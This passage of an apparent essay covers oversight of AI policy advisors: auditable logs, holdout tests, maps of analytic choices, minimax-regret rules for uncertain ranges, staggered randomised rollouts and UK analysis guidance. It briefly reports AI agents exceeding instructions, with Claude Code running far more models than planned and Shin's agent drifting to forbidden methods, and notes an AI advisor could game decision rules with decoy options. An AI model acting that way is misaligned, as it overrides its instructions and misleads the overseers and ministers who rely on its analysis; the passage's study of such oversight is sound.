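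Zampa thinks the agents probably write better papers on well-studied topics, since a judge that preferred familiar topics should have favoured human papers on them too. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 41 human papers. The difference between the two groups was within the range of chance on the Elo scale, though not on the tournament's other scale. Untried policies usually have a smaller literature, so either explanation would matter for them.

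The lab could test the judge by entering pairs of papers from agents with opposing beliefs, or papers based on shuffled data. If these papers ranked as highly as ordinary entries, a high rank would be weak evidence that a paper's estimate was right.

### Plans, logs, holdouts and maps

Four remedies are available, and they work against different faults.

| Remedy | Biased exploration | Biased reporting | An error common to all the analyses |
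|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Limits it, unless the plan is biased | Prevents it, if someone enforces the plan | No help |
| Complete log | Reveals it | Reveals it | No help |
| Holdout data opened once | Exposes lucky finds | Exposes lucky finds | No help |
| Map of choices | Shows which choices the agents neglected | Shows how the reported analysis differs from the rest | Helps only if someone tried an alternative |

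A plan takes the least effort of these, but it needs enforcing. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, but it ran about 53. The overseer should receive the plan before the advisor receives the outcome data. This may not help much for a famous policy, because the advisor's training data probably described the outcomes. The advisor can then write a plan that leads to the expected answer, even unintentionally.

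A log works only if the advisor can't edit it. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a simple way to arrange this for a forecasting problem. The agent may change one script. A separate program, which the agent may not change, scores each version, and every attempt stays in the log, including failures. Shin ran three searches, with 661 attempts in total, for a better way to combine economists' forecasts of euro area growth. The agent was instructed to tune one method and not to combine it with others. As progress slowed, the agent drifted towards other methods anyway, and the log recorded when this happened.

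Shin also withheld later data from the agent and used them once, after the searches ended. The table compares each search's best method with a simple average of the economists' forecasts.

| Search | Forecast error on the data used in the search | Forecast error on the later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 6% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All the gains shrank in the later data, and one disappeared. Those data cover only 36 quarters, so even the second search's advantage could be chance. Without them, though, the third search would have looked like a success.

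A policy analyst could hold back half the regions in the same way and run the chosen analysis on them once. This would expose an effect the advisor found by luck, but not a confounder that acts in every region, such as voluntary caution.

When there are too many analyses to read, a map of the choices made in them helps a reader interpret the log. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built such a map from the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, all on the red-card question. Reading only the written reports would have recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. A checklist fixed beforehand also misses many decisions. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the AI agents' decisions into 21 categories, a third of the decisions fit none of them.

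Balaji and colleagues found 17 choices that many analyses faced and analysts resolved differently. The choice that contributed most to whether an AI agent declared the hypothesis supported was how to calculate standard errors, which a minister would be unlikely to ask about. Together, the 17 choices predicted only about a quarter of the variation in the AI agents' verdicts. The map deliberately omits which way each option pushes the answer, so that reviewers judge the options on their merits.

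An overseer can also measure an advisor's bias directly by repeating the experiment and telling the advisor to hold opposing beliefs in different runs. For a lockdown, the overseer would do 20 runs with each belief on the real data, and 20 with each on data in which the regions have swapped lockdown dates at random. The 80 runs would cost about $134 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. If the estimates under the two beliefs differ almost as much on the swapped data as on the real data, the advisor's estimate depends heavily on the belief it was given.

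## How should overseers decide when the answer is a range?

An overseer who compares rival methods, tests for bias and discards the estimates that fail will often end up with a range instead of a single number, but the minister still has to choose a policy.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that analysts should report the range, even when it is as wide as his worst-case bounds. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for the usual alternative, which is to make exact predictions from assumptions nobody can defend. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. For example, the same case counts led to estimates that US stay-at-home orders added 107 cases per million and that they prevented 327. Another is "wishful extrapolation", in which an analyst assumes without good reason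 that a result carries over to a new setting. Manski blames incentives, because science rewards strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations. Developers of AI advisors probably face the same pressure, since a minister may prefer the product that gives a single number.

Manski's main example from the pandemic is the Imperial College report of 16 March 2020, by Ferguson and colleagues. They recommended suppression (pushing case numbers down and keeping them low) over mitigation (slowing the spread while protecting the people most at risk). In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) objects that they considered only the effects on health care, although they acknowledged "enormous social and economic costs". They also assumed what share of households would comply, and did not model how people would react to the epidemic. Manski concludes that the report could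 not show suppression was best, not that suppression was wrong.

Even the share of people infected was uncertain that spring. Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated from test results that between 1.7% and 61.8% of people in New York had been infected by 24 April 2020, assuming that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people and that the swab tests missed some infections. Testing more people with symptoms would not have narrowed this range much, but testing a random sample would have.

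In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) see no sign that current AI will handle missing data, including unobserved counterfactuals, better than people do. GPT-6 Astra almost never answered an unanswerable question in CausalDS, so this seems too pessimistic about AI's ability to recognise missing data, though recognising that an outcome is missing does not reveal what it was.

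### Three rules for one choice

Suppose the current policy leads to 100 deaths per million, and the checks show only that the untried policy would lead to between 40 and 130. Either policy could be better, so no rule can guarantee the best choice. As Manski puts it, the overseer can only make a "reasonable" one.

One rule is to assign probabilities to the possible death rates and choose the policy with the fewest expected deaths. If every value from 40 to 130 deaths per million is equally likely, the new policy has 85 expected deaths per million, and overseers would choose it. If only the two extremes are possible, they would choose it as long as the chance of 130 deaths is below two-thirds.

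The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. Under it, overseers would keep the current policy, with 100 deaths per million, because the new one could result in 130. But they would also keep the current policy if the new one's range were 1 to 101, giving up the chance to save 99 lives per million to avoid the risk of one extra death.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in hindsight, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

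| Choice | Deaths per million if the new policy leads to 40 | Deaths per million if it leads to 130 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current policy | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Switch everywhere | 40 | 130 | 30 |
| Switch in two-thirds of regions | 60 | 120 | 20 |

If every region must have the same policy, minimax regret favours switching. If regions can differ, it favours a split. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a formula for the split, which in terms of deaths is:

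share of regions that switch = (current deaths − lowest possible deaths) ÷ (highest possible deaths − lowest possible deaths)

Here that share is 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds. With a larger share, the regret would exceed 20 if the new policy turned out badly, and with a smaller share, it would exceed 20 if the policy turned out well.

These calculations count only deaths, a limitation close to the one Manski criticised in the Imperial report. Suppose ministers judge the new policy's other harms, such as lost schooling, to be as bad as 20 deaths per million. The range becomes 60 to 150, so the maximum regret is 40 from keeping the current policy and 50 from switching everywhere. If ministers must choose a single national policy, keeping the current one now minimises maximum regret. How to weigh schooling against deaths is a value judgement, so an AI advisor should show how its recommendation changes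 with the weight and leave the choice to ministers.

### When infection crosses borders

The maximum regret is 20 if deaths in each region depend only on that region's own policy. Manski warns that splitting may not work when one region's policy also affects other regions. His example is carbon emissions, which warm the whole planet wherever they come from.

Infections also cross borders. Suppose the new policy would reduce deaths to 40 per million if every region adopted it. If a third of the regions keep the old policy, travellers from those regions bring the virus back, and the regions that switched have 70 deaths per million. The other regions benefit a little from their neighbours and have 90. The national average is then about 77, which is 37 more than if every region had switched. The split risks a regret of at least 37, compared with 30 for switching everywhere.

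Travel between regions also distorts the government's estimate of the policy's effect. If regions with the policy have 70 deaths per million and regions without it have 90, the government would estimate that the policy prevents 20 deaths per million, when a national switch would have prevented 60. To choose a split, the overseer needs a model of how infection moves between regions. The simple formula is safer for islands, or for large regions with little travel between them.

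### Objections to minimax regret

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which policy minimax regret recommends. This can happen if every region must have the same policy and someone proposes a third one that would do badly where the new policy does well, and well where the new policy does badly.

| Policy | Deaths if the new policy does well | Deaths if it does badly | Largest regret without the third policy | Largest regret with it |
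|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| New | 40 | 130 | 30 | 70 |
| Third | 150 | 60 | | 110 |

The third policy has the largest regret, so the rule rejects it. But its 60 deaths are now the lowest toll in the bad case, which raises the new policy's regret from 30 to 70. The recommendation is now to keep the current policy rather than switch.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the violation does not lead the rule to choose a dominated option, one that another option matches or beats in every case. That is true, but the rule can still be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary warn in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) that firms could game it when a planner chooses between their projects. An official or an AI advisor that favoured the current policy could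 do the same by adding a suitable alternative.

An overseer can limit manipulation through added options by fixing the list early. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives a condition under which adding an option that is not strictly the best in any case cannot shift the choice from one existing option to another. The overseer therefore needs to look hardest at late additions that would be strictly the best in some case, and ask whether the government could carry them out.

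The decision also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If an analyst raises the top from 130 deaths to 190, switching everywhere risks a regret of 90, and the rule favours keeping the current policy, however unlikely 190 deaths may be. Anderson and Zachary point out that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may then choose a few scenarios just as arbitrarily. An AI advisor should therefore state which assumptions produce each end of its range.

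The rule of minimizing maximum regret may not give a unique answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, when the data don't show which policy is better, many ways of turning the data into a decision can tie for the lowest maximum regret. Two advisors could therefore apply the rule correctly and make different recommendations.

Bayesians object that probabilities still matter even when a decision-maker refuses to state them. In 1954 Leonard Savage, who had proposed minimax regret three years earlier, proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule that implies no such probabilities will sometimes violate a condition that seems reasonable.

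In the example, we can calculate probabilities that would justify the split. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) uses a "least favorable prior", the probabilities under which the planner's best choice does as badly as possible. Here, those are two-thirds for 130 deaths and one-third for 40. Both policies then have 100 expected deaths, and every choice, including the split, has an expected regret of 20. A Bayesian can reasonably ask why a government should plan as if the bad outcome were twice as likely as the good one.

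Manski answers that the decision maker may not know enough to specify a probability distribution. Bayesians often suggest a default distribution in such cases, but they disagree about which one to use, and the choice affects the decision.

An overseer may know too little to state exact probabilities but enough to rule some out. Anderson and Zachary describe a method for this case. Suppose only the two extremes are possible, and the overseer is confident that 130 deaths are no more likely than 40. Switching everywhere would then lead to at most 85 expected deaths, fewer than keeping the current policy. This is probably the most practical approach for an overseer. The advisor reports the probability of 130 deaths at which the two policies break even, here two-thirds, and the overseer only has to judge whether the real probability is higher or lower.

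The two schools can also agree on a split. Manski notes that a Bayesian may diversify too if each further loss matters more than the last, for example because hospitals are close to collapse.

### Introducing a policy so that it produces evidence

Splitting the regions also lets the government learn how well the new policy works and adjust the split. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. In an invented example from his 2009 paper, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the usual curriculum, and the average under a new programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4 years. The formula first gives the programme to 32.5% of pupils. As results arrive over four years, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%.

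He suggested something similar for COVID-19 policy across US states. But as he acknowledged, states choose their own policies, so those that adopt a measure may differ from those that don't. Assigning start dates by lottery avoids this problem.

Governments rarely tested their pandemic measures in this way. According to *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, researchers had registered 3,571 trials of COVID-19 drugs by April 2022, but only 35 of non-drug measures. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* recommends building evaluation into the way governments introduce such measures.

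Suppose a government plans to introduce a policy in 40 regions. It could proceed as follows:

1. It names the main outcome in advance, for example new infections in a random sample of residents. Deaths would be a poor choice for a short test because they come about three weeks after infection.
2. It draws lots for 20 regions to start now and 20 to start six weeks later.
3. It publishes the dates on which analysts will examine the results, and what result would end the delay or the policy itself.
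4. Analysts compare both groups over the same weeks, until the second group starts.

The stopping rule matters because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If analysts check five times at the usual 5% threshold and stop at the first significant result, about 14% of the time they will find an effect when the policy has none. The rule should therefore require stronger evidence at each check than the usual threshold does. Having a rule also makes it harder for a minister to stop at a convenient moment.

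Researchers in Guinea used delayed starts during the West African Ebola epidemic. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, the team listed that person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a "ring". It then randomly assigned each ring to immediate or delayed vaccination. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* reports that the delay was 21 days. The researchers compared new cases in the two groups over equal periods from the day of assignment.

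*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* reports the final results. Nobody who had received the vaccine developed Ebola ten or more days after assignment, but some unvaccinated people did. The estimated efficacy was 100%.

The benefit to a whole ring, including its unvaccinated members, was less certain. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak* gives an interim estimate of 75.1%, with a 95% interval from −7.1% to 94.2%. The whole-ring benefit is closer to what a government wants to know about a policy, but the interval includes zero, so the interim data were compatible with no benefit.

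The trial shows that researchers can randomise start dates in a deadly epidemic. A regional policy would be harder to test because there are far fewer regions than rings, and people travel between them. Residents of regions that start later may also change their behaviour early because they know the policy is coming.

The ethical objection to staggered dates is that some people must wait for a measure that might save them. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that a placebo group was unacceptable in Guinea because it would have left people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available. With a delay, everyone eligible could eventually get the vaccine, but some people might still catch Ebola while they waited. Waiting can do far more harm in a fast epidemic. If infections double every week, a region that waits three weeks starts with eight times as many. Staggered dates are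 therefore easier to defend for lifting restrictions, or when infections are growing slowly.

An untested measure can also do harm. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* argues that drugs and other measures should meet the same standards of evidence, and finds only one randomised trial of opening or closing schools. If a government cannot introduce a policy everywhere at once, drawing lots to decide which places get it first adds no overall delay.

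Critics also object that a lottery gives similar people different treatment. Manski replies that it treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance, but he accepts that it treats them unequally afterwards. Democracies already accept such unequal treatment in jury service and random tax audits. Whether they would accept it for school closures is a political question.

### What official guidance requires

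The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the UK's main guidance on the quality of government analysis. The current edition, published that July, adds advice on AI. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Departments that don't follow a recommendation must explain why.

The book recommends a log of assumptions that describes each one, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, why, and who approved it. A good log for the estimate of 23,000 deaths in England would have shown that the voluntary measures moved as well. Such a log is harder to produce for an AI advisor that answers from what it has learned, because nobody has written down the assumptions behind its answer.

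The book also recommends that the person who commissions an analysis explain how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. It says analysts should look for sources of uncertainty when they plan the work and quantify their effects when they carry it out. It does not tell ministers how to choose when the result is a range.

The rules on independent review are stricter. Someone other than the analyst must check every analysis, even a quick one. The amount of checking depends on the risk and complexity, and the most demanding work may need an external review.

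The book usually treats AI as a "black box", a model whose inner workings are hard to see or explain. For such models, it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the outputs. It advises analysts to test a model on data they did not use to build it, and suggests comparing the outputs of generative AI with "ground truths". Counterfactual claims have no ground truth to compare with, and the book offers no alternative for them.

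Another UK government page, *Quality assuring analysis*, applies these checks to anything that turns an input into an output, including machine learning models and "back-of-napkin-type calculations". A minister's question to an AI advisor seems to fit that description. But *The AQuA Book* has no specific rules for AI advisors. It doesn't address whether one AI system may review another's work, whether two runs of the same model count as independent, or whether an advisor must disclose every specification it tried.

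It requires one named person to be accountable for each role, including analyst and reviewer. A department could apply this to an AI advisor by making one person responsible for its analysis and another for reviewing it.
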